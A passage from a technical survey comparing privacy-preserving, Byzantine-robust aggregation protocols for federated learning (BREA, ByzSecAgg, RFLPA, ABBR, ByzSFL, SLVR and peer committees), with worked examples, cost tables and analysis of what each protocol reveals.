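| Servers | Two or more | Two | Two | One |
| Updates stay private if | One server is honest | One server is honest | One server is honest | Fewer than about a third of clients are malicious |
| The sum is correct if | All servers are honest | Both servers are honest | Both servers follow the protocol | The server is honest and fewer than about a third of clients are malicious |
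| Checks | Any on a single update | L2 bound | L2 bound and entry size | Any on a single update |
| Client traffic per parameter | 590 bytes | 8 bytes (calculated) | 520 bytes | 13,000 bytes |

PINE is the best choice for phones if a second server is available and an L2 bound is enough. ELSA's advantage is that its running times have been measured for large updates. For a norm bound with a single server, Armadillo is a better choice than EIFFeL, since it too removes cheating clients and needs about 41 bytes per parameter. EIFFeL is still useful for other checks on small models. None of these four protocols compares clients' updates with one another, which requires a different kind of computation.

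Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider a second server unrealistic for federated learning because it would have to do as much work as the first, which would make sense only for an organisation that also wanted the model. They give the example of Meta and Google training a model together on their users' data. The objection is weaker for collecting statistics, where the servers have less work to do and organisations have shared it. Rathee and colleagues list Firefox telemetry and the analysis of COVID-19 exposure notifications among the systems that divide trust this way.

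### Deployment and standardization

Rothblum and colleagues, three of whom work at Apple, report that Prio's approach is used in practice. The known deployments collect statistics about software use or public health. There is still no evidence that any operator runs such checks on model updates.

The main specification is *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026). It defines Prio3, a descendant of Prio that computes general statistics, and Poplar1, which finds values that many clients share. The version of 14 August 2026 is still an Internet-Draft, a working document that can change at any time. It comes from a research group of the Internet Research Task Force. Barnes and colleagues intend to publish it as an informational document, so even the final version will not be an internet standard.

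The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, is developing a Distributed Aggregation Protocol that uses these functions to process clients' reports. Its draft extension *DAP-Taskprov* (May 2026) describes how each collection task fixes the function it uses, how reports are batched, and the minimum batch size.

Cloudflare's software library, based on an earlier draft, implements five types of Prio3: counts, sums, sums of vectors, histograms, and vectors that count several selected items at once. The type for sums of vectors could carry a model update with a limit on each entry, but none of the five enforces an L2 bound.

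## Comparing hidden updates with one another or with a reference

The checks in the previous two sections work because a client knows every number it has to prove something about. It can prove that its own update is short, but not how far its update lies from another client's, because it cannot see the other update. The squared distance between two updates $u$ and $v$ is

$$\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2\,u\cdot v .$$

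Each client could prove the length of its own update, but the dot product $u \cdot v$ of two clients' updates multiplies numbers that the clients hide from each other. Parties who hold only shares or ciphertexts therefore have to compute it, and Krum requires it for every pair of clients. A cosine rule such as FLTrust is easier to compute because it compares each update with only one reference.

The median is the hardest of these rules because the parties must compare hidden numbers for every parameter. Suppose five clients hold the values 4, 5, 7, 11 and 40, and all values lie between 0 and 63. The parties can find the median by testing whether at least three values are below 32, then below 16, 8, 4, 6 and 7. The answers are yes, yes, yes, no, no and no, so the median is 7. Each answer follows from the median, so the search reveals nothing else. But a single parameter takes six rounds, each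 with five secure comparisons, or sixteen rounds if the values are 16-bit.

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) presents BREA, a single-server system. To avoid secure comparisons, BREA uses a Krum-style rule and lets the server see the distances between updates.

### BREA: distances computed on shares

A BREA client multiplies each entry of its update by a constant (1,024 in most of the experiments) and rounds the result up or down at random. It rounds 3.7 to 4 with probability 0.7 and to 3 with probability 0.3, so the rounding is correct on average. The client then sends every other client a Shamir share of the whole update. It also publishes commitments so the recipients can check that their shares come from the same polynomial.

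Suppose the five values above are one-parameter updates and client 5, which holds 40, is malicious. Client 1 hides its update, 4, in the line $4 + 3x$, and client 3 hides its update, 7, in the line $7 + x$. Each sends client $j$ a share, which is the value of its line at $x = j$. Every client then subtracts one share from the other, squares the difference and sends the result to the server.

| Client | Share of client 1's update | Share of client 3's update | Squared difference |
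|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 25 |
| 5 | 19 | 12 | 49 |

The lines differ by $3 - 2x$, so the results lie on the parabola $(3-2x)^2$. The server fits the parabola and finds that its value at $x = 0$ is 9, the squared distance between 4 and 7. Three points determine a parabola, and the other two let the server correct one false result, as in EIFFeL.

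The clients do the same for the other nine pairs, so the server learns all ten squared distances. With one attacker among five clients, a client's Krum score is the sum of its two smallest squared distances.

| Client | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 9 | 49 | 1,296 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | – | 4 | 36 | 1,225 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | – | 16 | 1,089 | 13 |
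| 4 | 49 | 36 | 16 | – | 841 | 52 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 1,225 | 1,089 | 841 | – | 1,930 |

Suppose the server selects clients 1, 2 and 3, which have the lowest scores, and announces the list. Each client adds its shares of those three clients' updates and sends the total to the server. If client 2 used the line $5 + 2x$, the totals lie on $16 + 6x$, so the server learns that the three updates add up to 16.

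BREA itself recomputes the scores after each choice, and it needs more clients than this example has. With $n$ clients, of which $f$ are malicious, $D$ drop out and $t$ pool their shares, it can select $s$ updates if

$$n \ge 2f + 1 + \max(s + 2,\; D + 2t) .$$

The server needs at least eight clients to select three updates when one client is an attacker. With 100 clients, of which ten are attackers and ten drop out, it can select up to 77 updates, and up to 34 clients can pool their shares without learning anything about the other clients' updates.

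### What BREA reveals

Only the server learns the distances. In this one-parameter example, it can use them to work out every update. From the distances, it knows that the updates are $x$, $x+1$, $x+3$, $x+7$ and $x+36$, or the mirror image. The first three add up to 16, so $3x + 4 = 16$ and $x = 4$. The mirror image would require $3x - 4 = 16$, which has no whole-number solution.

With a million parameters, the server cannot recover individual updates from only their sum and the distances between them. Knowing some clients' updates would help the server, but So and colleagues leave collusion between the server and clients out of scope.

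A more serious problem is that BREA's commitments can reveal the updates. BREA commits to an entry $w$ as $\psi^{w}$, where $\psi$ is a public number, and leaves out the random factor $h^r$ that hides the number in the commitments described earlier. Working out $w$ from $\psi^w$ is hard only if $w$ could be almost any number in a huge range. A rounded model parameter typically has a few thousand plausible values, and anyone who sees the commitment can try them all, much as RoFL's server searches for the sum. The experiments used a modulus of about 4.3 billion, which is small enough to search every value. An operator would have to add the random factor and use a larger modulus before BREA could protect anyone's data.

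The distances can also wrap around the modulus. So and colleagues assume that the modulus is large enough to prevent this, but the protocol doesn't force a malicious client's update to satisfy that assumption. An update that is far too long could therefore appear close to the honest ones, so the server should run a range or norm check first.

When 12 of 40 clients sent random vectors in experiments, BREA reached about the same accuracy on handwritten digits and small colour photographs as plain averaging did without attackers. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a simple norm bound would almost certainly have rejected random vectors of that size too. BREA's convergence proof also relies on Krum's assumption that honest clients have similar data.

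Communication and computation grow quickly with the number of clients. Each client sends every other client a share the same size as its update. Each client also has to use the shares it holds to compute the distance between every pair of updates, which takes about 5 billion multiplications per round with 100 clients and a million parameters.

### ByzSecAgg: smaller shares

Packing several numbers into one polynomial makes the shares smaller. For example, the parabola $4 + x + 2x^2$ has the value 4 at $x = 0$ and 5 at $x = -1$, so it can hold both numbers as secrets. Its shares at $x = 1, 2, 3$ and $4$ are 7, 14, 25 and 40, and any three of them recover both secrets. But two shares reveal an equation that links the secrets, whereas two shares of a parabola with a single secret would reveal nothing about that secret. Packing therefore reduces traffic, but it either tolerates fewer colluding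 clients or requires more clients to recover the result.

*ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) cuts each update into $K$ parts and uses them as coefficients of one polynomial. Computing distances between updates from such packed shares is difficult, so each client shares its update twice, the second time with the parts in reverse order.

Suppose two updates differ by (3, 4), so their squared distance is 25. With $K = 2$, the difference between the first polynomials is $3 + 4x$ and the difference between the second ones is $4 + 3x$, apart from random terms in higher powers of $x$. Their product is

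$$(3 + 4x)(4 + 3x) = 12 + 25x + 12x^2 .$$

The coefficient of $x$ is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$, the squared distance. The random terms do not affect it because they start at $x^2$. The constant term, 12, would reveal the product of the two parts to the server. The clients therefore add random polynomials that mask every coefficient except the one the server needs.

ByzSecAgg also replaces BREA's commitments to single entries with one commitment per part, regardless of the part's length. The following formulas give how many numbers each party sends or receives, with $n$ clients and $\ell$ parameters.

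| | BREA | ByzSecAgg ($K > 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by each client | $n\ell + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$ | $\frac{2n\ell}{K} + \frac{3n(n-1)}{2}$ |
| Received by the server | $(2f+t+1)\ell + (t+f+\frac12)n(n-1)$ | $\big(1+\frac{2f+t}{K}\big)\ell + (t+f+K-\frac12)n(n-1)$ |
| Commitments per client | $t\ell$ | $3K+4t-2$ |

The clients can choose $K$ up to $(n-D+1)/2 - f - t$. One of the paper's examples has 1,000 clients and 21.8 million parameters, with 100 malicious clients, 100 colluding clients and 200 dropouts. The best choice is $K = 200$. Each client then sends 220 million numbers instead of 21.8 billion and makes 998 commitments instead of 2.2 billion. The server receives 454 million numbers instead of 6.8 billion.

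These counts make ByzSecAgg's communication look smaller than it is, because the shares and the commitments use the same large modulus. At the usual level of security, each number takes 32 bytes, so a client would still send 7 GB per round. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues compare only communication and report no running times.

The server still learns every pairwise distance. The commitments again have no random factor, but each covers a long part of the update, so an observer can only check guesses for the whole part, not for individual entries. A trusted authority also has to generate the public values for the commitments and keep one number secret. Anyone who learned that number could open a commitment as a different update from the one originally committed.

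### RFLPA: similarity to a reference

Comparing updates with a reference avoids the work for each pair of clients. Mai, Yan and Pang, in *RFLPA*, which they presented in 2024, apply the FLTrust rule to packed shares. In the experiments, the server computed its reference update $g_0$ from 200 clean examples. Each client rescales its own update to the length of $g_0$, giving $\bar g_i$, and shares the result. The weight of client $i$ is

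$$T_i = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\bar g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_0\rVert^2}\Big),$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, with negative values set to zero. The new step is the weighted average of the $\bar g_i$.

In this example the reference is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Client | Original update | Rescaled update | Cosine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 6) | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
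| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 5) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 (malicious) | (−30, −40) | (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

The weighted sum is (3.84, 6.88) and the weights add up to 1.76, so the average is about (2.18, 3.91). The third client has no influence, although its original update was five times as long as the longest honest one.

To get the cosines, the clients multiply their shares of each update by their shares of the reference. Since each polynomial contains several entries, this gives several partial results. Suppose a client packs the update (2, −1, 4, 5) two entries at a time, and the reference is (1, 2, 0, 3). The products in the first position of each pack add up to 2, and those in the second position add up to 13. The server should learn only the total, 15, so the clients share their partial results with one another again and add them up before sending anything to the server. The same procedure gives the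 squared length of each update, which the server uses to catch clients that did not rescale.

Phones can't easily connect to one another, so RFLPA encrypts and signs all messages between clients and sends them through the server, whereas BREA assumes direct connections. The table shows how overhead grows, leaving out constant factors, and its entries for BREA describe an improved version.

| | BREA | RFLPA |
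|---|---|---|
| Client traffic | $n\ell + n$ | $\ell + n$ |
| Client computation | $n\ell\log^2 n + n^2\ell$ | $(\ell + n^2)\log^2 n$ |
| Server traffic | $n\ell + n^2$ | $n\ell + n^2$ |
| Server computation | $(n^2 + n\ell)\log^2 n\,\log\log n$ | $(\ell + n)\log^2 n\,\log\log n$ |

Client traffic no longer grows in proportion to $n\ell$ because each polynomial holds more parameters as the number of clients grows. If each polynomial holds $0.1n$ parameters, a client sends $n$ shares, each $10/n$ times as long as the client's update, so the shares total ten times the update's length for any $n$.

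Mai and colleagues measured both systems on a 16-core machine with a digit classifier of 1.6 million parameters. They also ran RFLPA with Krum instead of the cosine rule, which separates the effect of packing from the effect of the cosine rule's lower overhead.

| Per round | BREA | RFLPA | RFLPA with Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client traffic, 400 clients | 2,544 MB | 83 MB | 82 MB |
| Client time, 100 clients | 45 min | 3.4 min | 14 min |
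| Server time, 100 clients | 76 min | 6.7 min | 32 min |
| Client time, 400 clients | 294 min | 43 min | 76 min |
| Server time, 400 clients | 287 min | 26 min | 63 min |

Packing accounts for all of the saving in traffic and much of the saving in time. RFLPA sends about 52 bytes per parameter, not much more than the 41 Armadillo sends for a norm bound. Time is a bigger obstacle than traffic. With 100 clients, 500 rounds would take about three and a half days if the server starts its work after the clients finish, and a phone would be slower than the test machine.

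When 30% of clients sent random updates, RFLPA reached 69% accuracy on small colour photographs, compared with 68% for BREA and 13% for plain averaging. Without attackers, RFLPA reached 74%, BREA 70% and plain averaging 76%.

The attackers in these tests poisoned their updates but otherwise followed the protocol. False shares are harder to tolerate. With 100 clients, the experiments used polynomials of degree 40, so the products have degree 80 and it takes 81 correct results to determine each one. By the paper's formula, the number of dropouts plus twice the number of false results can be at most 19, so ten clients that send false results could spoil a round even if no client drops out. RFLPA also has no range check, so its length test has the same wraparound problem as BREA's distances.

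### What the reference reveals

The RFLPA server learns how similar each update is to the reference, including negative similarities, which the weights hide. It also learns the length of each rescaled update, which it already knows if the client is honest. The server sends the weights to all clients, so clients also learn how similar the others' updates are to the reference. A similarity is one number per client per round, so it reveals much less than a full list of distances.

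But this holds only if the server follows the protocol. Mai and colleagues claim security against an active server, and signatures do prevent it from forging the clients' messages, but the clients cannot check the weights it announces. If the server assigned a weight of zero to every client but one, the average would be that client's rescaled update. A malicious server could also choose a reference with a single non-zero entry and read that entry of every rescaled update, because the clients receive only shares of the reference and cannot see what it contains. Clients can therefore count on privacy only against a semi-honest server, unless they verify the weights and the reference.

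### Two servers and random projection

Two servers can take over the work that BREA and RFLPA give to the clients. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi proposed such a design at the same time as BREA, according to So and colleagues. The servers, which must not collude, jointly run a robust rule, and the clients can go offline after sending their parts.

The servers still need a multiplication for every parameter and every pair of clients. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports the time for a private version of FLAME, a rule that also filters updates by their distances. One round takes 14,840 seconds, or about four hours, with only 32 clients and ResNet-18, an image model with about 11 million parameters. Those clients form 496 pairs, which require about 5.5 billion secure multiplications.

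ABBR replaces each update with a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries and computes the distances between updates from these lists. As in PINE's length test, a random combination of entries gives a rough estimate of a vector's length. If two updates differ by (3, 4), the combinations 3 + 4 = 7 and 3 − 4 = −1 have squares that average to 25, the true squared distance.

The servers can compute such combinations without exchanging messages. Suppose the difference has two entries, 3 and 4, which the servers hold as 71 + 32 and 50 + 54, modulo 100. Server A adds 71 and 50 and gets 21, while server B adds 32 and 54 and gets 86. These are valid parts of the sum, 7, because 21 + 86 = 107, which wraps to 7. Both servers generate the same public matrix of random numbers from a shared seed. A client must not learn the seed before it sends its update, or it could choose a harmful change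 that the combinations cancel out.

The number of combinations depends on the number of clients and the error the operator will accept, but not on the size of the model. The number of secure multiplications therefore falls from the order of $n^2\ell$ to $n^2 \log n$. The servers still have to compute the combinations from the full updates, but they can do this locally, without communicating.

Since the distances are only approximate, a malicious update near the threshold may pass. ABBR therefore scales down the accepted updates where necessary before adding them up in their full dimension. Zhang and colleagues tested it with four filtering rules, including Krum and FLAME, and report nearly the same robustness as with exact distances.

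The servers keep the distances secret-shared and run the filter by MPC, so they learn which clients passed but not how far apart the updates were. This is a clear improvement over BREA and ByzSecAgg, but it requires two servers that follow the protocol and never combine their shares.

### Homomorphic encryption and proofs of weight

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. In an additive scheme such as Paillier's, multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of the two hidden numbers. Fully homomorphic schemes also allow the hidden numbers to be multiplied, so a server could in principle compute Krum or a cosine on encrypted updates. Comparisons are again the most awkward step, because the server has to build them from additions and multiplications. Another party must hold the decryption key, since a server with it could read every update.

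This approach is very slow for robust rules. With 100 clients and the same 1.6 million parameters, Mai and colleagues measured server times of 30 hours per round for PBFL and 37 hours for ShieldFL, two systems that filter encrypted updates by cosine similarity. RFLPA's server took under seven minutes. PBFL and ShieldFL also require two parties that do not collude, so the operator still has to find a second organisation.

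*ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this computation by having each client calculate its own FLTrust weight. The client can do this because the reference is public, so it knows every number involved. The client encrypts its weight and its weighted, rescaled update, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated both correctly. This is a Groth16 proof, which consists of three group elements and takes the same time to verify however large the model is. Producing the proof takes much longer, and the work grows with the size of the model.

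One server checks the proofs and adds up the ciphertexts of the clients that pass. A second server, which holds the key, decrypts only the totals. In the example above, it would learn the weighted sum (3.84, 6.88) and the total weight 1.76, but not that the individual weights were 0.96, 0.80 and 0. ByzSFL therefore reveals less than RFLPA. Clients also receive the dataset behind the reference, so they can check it. But this also lets malicious clients know the reference before they choose their updates.

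The two servers must not collude, and the server with the key must not collude with any client. That server also generates the keys for the Groth16 proofs, and whoever generates those keys can keep enough information to forge proofs. The operator therefore has to trust that server not to help a malicious client.

Fan and colleagues claim that ByzSFL is about 100 times faster than existing solutions. Traffic may still be a problem, because the client encrypts each entry separately. With a 2,048-bit Paillier key, a common size, each ciphertext takes 512 bytes, so an update with a million parameters would take 512 MB. Packing several entries into each ciphertext, as ACORN does with its masked numbers, would reduce the traffic but complicate the proof.

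### Running the ordinary rule in an enclave

A hardware enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps a program and its data out of reach of the machine's owner. The chip can sign a statement of which program is running inside. Clients check this statement and encrypt their updates for the enclave, which decrypts them, runs the rule and releases only the result. Medians and trimmed means take little more computation than they do without protection, because the enclave compares decrypted numbers.

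Clients have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. They also have to trust that the server's operator cannot infer the data from outside, for instance by watching which parts of memory the program uses or how long it takes. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from commercial enclaves in such ways. Ordinary sorting reads memory in an order that depends on the values, which can reveal information about them, so the program needs a sorting method whose steps are the same for any values.

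### Choosing a system

The table compares what clients have to trust and what the operator learns in each case. The row for BREA assumes that the operator has repaired its commitments.

| System | Servers | Updates stay private if | Revealed besides the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREA | One | The server follows the protocol and does not collude with clients | All pairwise distances and the selected clients |
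| ByzSecAgg | One | The server follows the protocol and at most $t$ clients collude | All pairwise distances and the selected clients |
| RFLPA | One | The server follows the protocol and at most 30 of 100 clients collude | Each update's similarity to the reference |
| ABBR | Two | The servers follow the protocol and do not collude | The accepted clients |
| ByzSFL | Two | The servers do not collude, nor does the key holder collude with clients | The total weight and which proofs failed |
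| Enclave | One | The chip and the program keep their data secret | Only what the program releases |

RFLPA is the most practical choice for a single server with about 100 clients and a model of about a million parameters, provided the operator has suitable reference data and adds a range check. Without reference data, the operator can use RFLPA with Krum, which has much lower overhead than BREA but reveals the distances between updates. An operator that can find an independent second server should prefer ABBR for distance-based rules, because it keeps the distances hidden. For a cosine rule, ByzSFL reveals the least, but the operator should first measure how long its own clients take to produce the proofs.

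## Testing hidden updates on other clients' private data

An update of ordinary length that lies close to the other clients' updates can still make the model worse. A more direct test is to add the update to the current model and check whether the updated model makes fewer errors on test data.

If the test data are public, the client can run this test itself and prove the result, as ByzSFL's clients do with their weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) describes a system in which each client commits to its model and uses a Groth16 proof to prove its accuracy on a public dataset. But a malicious client knows the test in advance, and public data may not resemble the clients' private data.

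*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) uses clients' private data to test updates. Clients secret-share their updates and small validation samples among nodes that run a multi-party computation (MPC). The nodes test each update on other clients' samples without seeing the update or the samples. A client could not prove the result by itself because it doesn't know the other clients' samples.

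### How SLVR scores an update

If up to $k$ clients may be malicious, SLVR draws a random committee of $2k+1$ clients to supply the samples. Even if all $k$ malicious clients are chosen, the other $k+1$ members are honest.

The score of client $i$'s update on member $j$'s sample $D_j$ measures how much the update improves accuracy. In its simplest form, it is

$$s_{ij} = \mathrm{acc}(w_t + u_i,\, D_j) - \mathrm{acc}(w_t,\, D_j),$$

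where $\mathrm{acc}$ is the fraction of the sample that a model classifies correctly. If the current model gets six of ten images right and the updated model gets seven, the score is 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

The nodes compute this by running the whole neural network on shares. They multiply hidden pixels by hidden weights, apply each ReLU by testing whether a hidden number is positive, and check whether the largest output belongs to the hidden label.

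Each update now has $2k+1$ scores. The nodes drop the $k/2$ highest and the $k/2$ lowest, average the rest, and rank the updates by this trimmed mean without revealing the ranking.

An update with a good score could still be long enough to outweigh all the others in the sum, so the nodes also compute each update's length and set a limit based on the median. In RoFL, clients report their own lengths and can lie about them. SLVR's nodes calculate the lengths from the shares, so a client can influence the median only by changing its actual update.

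Finally, the nodes add up the accepted updates. To avoid revealing which ones they accepted, they can first multiply each update by a hidden bit that is 1 if the update passed and 0 if it failed. If the three example clients send 5, 8 and 4 and the second update fails, the nodes compute $1\cdot5 + 0\cdot8 + 1\cdot4 = 9$.

The nodes receive only shares, and committee members never receive another client's update. The intended output is the sum of the accepted updates, which everyone uses to obtain the new model. This privacy depends on an honest majority of nodes, because a majority could pool their shares to reconstruct every update and validation sample.

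Such a breach would be more serious in SLVR than in the earlier protocols because SLVR's nodes hold shares of actual examples, such as patients' scans. Colluding nodes could recover these examples directly by combining their shares. Two colluding ELSA servers could read the clients' updates, but they would still have to reconstruct the training data from them. A hospital using SLVR would have to decide whether it may send out patient data, even as shares.

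### Malicious committee members

A malicious client on the committee can submit bad validation data, such as mislabeled samples, to lower honest clients' scores or raise those of its accomplices. Cryptography does not prevent this, because the nodes correctly compute the accuracy on whatever sample they receive. SLVR relies on the trimmed mean to limit the damage.

Suppose two clients may be malicious, so the committee has five members and the nodes drop the highest and lowest scores. The table shows scores in percentage points for an honest update and a harmful one, first with one malicious member and then with two. The manipulated scores are −50 and 50.

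| Update | Malicious members | Scores | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 10, 20, 10, 0, −50 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Harmful | 1 | −30, −20, −40, −10, 50 | −20 | −20 |
| Honest | 2 | 10, 20, 10, −50, −50 | −10 | 10 |
| Harmful | 2 | −30, −20, −40, 50, 50 | 0 | −20 |

With one malicious member, the nodes drop the manipulated scores and rank the honest update first. With two malicious members, one manipulated score remains in each row, and the harmful update ranks above the honest one. The committee has an honest majority in both cases, which is enough to protect a median but not this trimmed mean.

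Choi and colleagues analyse extreme manipulation, in which the malicious members' scores take the most damaging values possible. This is the right worst case for a trimmed mean because raising one score can never lower the mean, so the only advantage of a moderate value is that it may be harder to detect. The model is also pessimistic, since a real member cannot set scores directly. It has to submit one sample on which all updates are scored, and the scores of two updates on that sample can differ by at most 100 points.

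With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the committee has 21 members. The nodes drop the five highest and five lowest scores for each update and average the remaining 11. If five members are malicious and give a harmful update the highest possible scores, the nodes drop those five scores and the five lowest honest ones. The update's score is then the average of the 11 highest of the 16 honest scores. If the same members mark down an honest update, its score is the average of the 11 lowest honest scores. The honest update still ranks above the harmful one if its average is higher.

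So even with few enough malicious members, the correct order depends on honest members' scores clearly separating good updates from bad ones. If clients' data differ so much that the scores for good and bad updates overlap, a harmful update may rank above a good one. The five-member table also shows that an honest majority alone doesn't guarantee the right order. A guarantee needs a further assumption about how many members are malicious or how far apart the honest scores are.

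The theorem also concerns the scores an update receives, not the harm it does. A backdoor that changes predictions only on inputs missing from the samples does not change any honest score.

### How often the committee goes wrong

The chance that a random committee of 21 contains exactly $x$ of the ten malicious clients is

$$\Pr[X=x] = \binom{10}{x}\binom{90}{21-x}\Big/\binom{100}{21} .$$

The following figures are a calculation from this formula and do not come from the SLVR paper.

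| Malicious members | Probability | Manipulated scores left among the 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 99.47% | None |
| 6 | 0.47% | 1 |
| 7 | 0.05% | 2 |
| 8 or more | 0.004% | 3 to 5 |

The last column assumes that all malicious members push an update's scores in the same direction. The probability that a committee has more than five malicious members is 0.53%, or about one in 190 draws. If the system draws a new committee in each of 500 rounds, it will draw 2.6 such committees on average, and the probability of drawing at least one is 93%.

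With six malicious members, their one surviving score can shift the comparison between two updates by up to 100/11, or about nine percentage points. This could reverse the order of two updates with similar scores but not hide one that ruins the model. An update that lowers accuracy by 60 points on every honest sample would still score below −45. An occasional committee with six malicious members is therefore tolerable, particularly since the norm check still limits the length of any update that passes.

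To rule out this failure, an operator could drop the ten highest and ten lowest scores, which leaves only the median. The median always lies within the range of the honest scores, even if all ten malicious clients are on the committee. But it is a single score, which is a coarse measure when each sample is small.

### What the accuracy test costs

The nodes have to evaluate a neural network for every combination of update and validation point. If each of the 21 committee members supplies ten small colour images, 100 updates require 21,000 evaluations per round. The table gives a rough count for LeNet-5, an image model with about 62,000 parameters, and the much larger ResNet-18.

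| | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications per image | 650,000 | 560 million |
| ReLU comparisons per image | 6,500 | 560,000 |
| Multiplications per round | 14 billion | 12 trillion |
| ReLU comparisons per round | 140 million | 12 billion |

For ResNet-18, this is about 200 times as many multiplications as Krum needs to compute all the distances between the same 100 updates. The difference in traffic can be smaller, because some MPC protocols add up a whole row of products while sending only one number. Most of the traffic in these protocols comes from comparisons.

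Choi and colleagues timed SLVR with both networks, for 10 and 20 clients on fast and slow connections. They used ten validation points, assumed the nodes were semi-honest, and simulated all the parties on one machine. A real deployment would use separate machines with varying speeds and connections, and protecting against malicious nodes would add further work.

The timings are also hard to extend to larger groups, because more clients mean both more updates and a larger committee. If a tenth of the clients are malicious, the nodes have to test 30 update-sample pairs with 10 clients, 100 pairs with 20 clients and 2,100 pairs with 100 clients.

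On a slow connection, the amount of data the nodes send matters more than the delay in each exchange. ResNet-18 applies ReLUs in 17 successive layers. If the comparisons in each layer take ten exchanges of 50 milliseconds, the nodes wait 8.5 seconds in total, no matter how many images they test in parallel. But the amount of data grows with every image and every update.

Using fewer images reduces the work but makes the test less precise. With ten images, the accuracy a member measures can change only in steps of 10 percentage points. Even with 210 images from the whole committee, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about three points. All updates are tested on the same images, which removes some of this error when the nodes compare updates. But late in training, an honest update may improve accuracy by much less than one point. The test can therefore catch an update that does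 obvious damage, but it cannot reliably rank honest updates.

SLVR is therefore best suited to small groups of organisations training a small model. Its main advantage over a public test set is that the organisations can replace their test samples as their data change.

### Replacing the server with a committee of peers

*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) addresses malicious computing parties, a case that SLVR's timings don't cover. It is meant for groups such as competing banks, none of which would trust another to run the server. The participants, called peers, randomly choose some of their number to form an aggregation committee, which does the server's work by MPC. SLVR also has a committee, but it supplies test data rather than running the computation.

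To elect the committee, every peer commits to some random bits. Once all have committed, they reveal their bits, which together determine who serves. As long as one peer chose its bits honestly, the others cannot steer the election. The clients then send shares of their updates to the committee members, who check them, compute the aggregate and send it to all peers. Each peer accepts the aggregate that most members report, so a malicious minority of the committee cannot falsify it.

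With 10% of peers malicious, Franzese and colleagues use a committee of 46, which keeps the chance of losing the honest majority below $2^{-40}$. This calculation assumes that members are drawn independently, so it suits large populations. In a group of 100 peers with ten malicious ones, 21 members are enough to guarantee an honest majority, by the same reasoning as in SLVR. With 1,000 peers and 100 malicious ones, the same guarantee would take 201 members, but 46 are enough if the peers accept the tiny risk.

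Members who go offline also weaken the committee. To tolerate losing 10% of its honest members, it has to grow from 46 to 60 members.

### Letting clients do part of the server's work

MPC makes every operation slow, so Franzese and colleagues move as much work as possible to the clients. They split a robust rule into two steps. Each client first prepares its own update, for example by shortening it, and the committee then only has to combine the prepared updates.

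A malicious client could prepare its update incorrectly, but it rarely has to prove that it followed the instructions. Suppose the first step limits every entry to between −1 and 1. A client that skips this step and submits (0.3, −1) gains nothing, because honestly preparing the update (0.3, −1) would have given the same result. The robust rule already has to cope with any update a client might choose, so the committee only needs to check that some update could have produced the prepared vector. Franzese and colleagues call this property computational surjectivity, which also requires an efficient way to find such an update.

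They apply the idea to three rules. Robust stochastic aggregation, or RSA (not the encryption scheme of that name), reduces each entry to a vote on whether the parameter should rise or fall. In the earlier example, 99 honest clients proposed +0.1 and one malicious client sent −100. Under RSA, this becomes 99 votes against one, however large the malicious number is. But a tiny honest change also counts as much as a large one.

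Each client sends its votes as shares of bits. The committee checks that $x(1-x) = 0$ for every bit $x$, as in Prio, and combines these equations with random weights, as in ACORN. It reveals only the weighted sum, which is zero for valid votes. Adding the bits then gives the result, because if $k$ of $m$ clients vote for a rise, the rises outnumber the falls by $2k - m$.

The second rule, centred clipping, normally shortens any update that exceeds a maximum L2 length. Franzese and colleagues limit each entry of the update instead, because the committee can check this bit by bit. The robustness proof for the original rule does not cover this version, but they found similar accuracy under known attacks in their experiments.

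For FLTrust, each client applies to its update the rotation that moves the reference onto the first axis, then scales the result to length 1. In the previous section, the reference was (3, 4) and the first client's rescaled update was (4, 3). That update becomes (0.96, −0.28), up to the sign of the second entry. The first entry is the cosine between the update and the reference, which is the client's weight. The committee checks that the vector has length 1 and that its first entry is not negative. It must then multiply hidden numbers to apply the weights, which requires more than two thirds of its members to be honest. This raises the committee size to 121, or 218 if it must also tolerate losing 10% of the honest members.

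### Speed and robustness of the peer-to-peer protocol

With 1,000 peers and 100,000 parameters, the committee's aggregation step for RSA took about 46 seconds of processor time per round. By the ratios Franzese and colleagues report, FLTrust would take nearly five minutes and centred clipping about 23 minutes. Part of the gap arises because RSA used 1 bit per entry, while FLTrust used 16 and centred clipping used 32. These times grow in proportion to the number of peers and the number of parameters.

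In experiments on handwritten letters and digits, with ten malicious clients among 50 and four attacks, RSA's rounds were fast, but it needed so many more of them that training took the longest overall. Centred clipping reached the highest final accuracy. All clients drew their data from the same distribution, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods would perform across hospitals or banks with different customers.

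In principle, Franzese and colleagues' protocol could run SLVR's test if clients submitted validation samples along with their updates. Their security theorem covers any rule that fits the two steps, and it allows for malicious committee members. But an accuracy test depends on one client's update and another client's data, so neither client can do it in advance. The committee would have to evaluate the neural network, with many more members than the few nodes MPC systems typically use for this. Franzese and colleagues tested only rules that don't require this evaluation.

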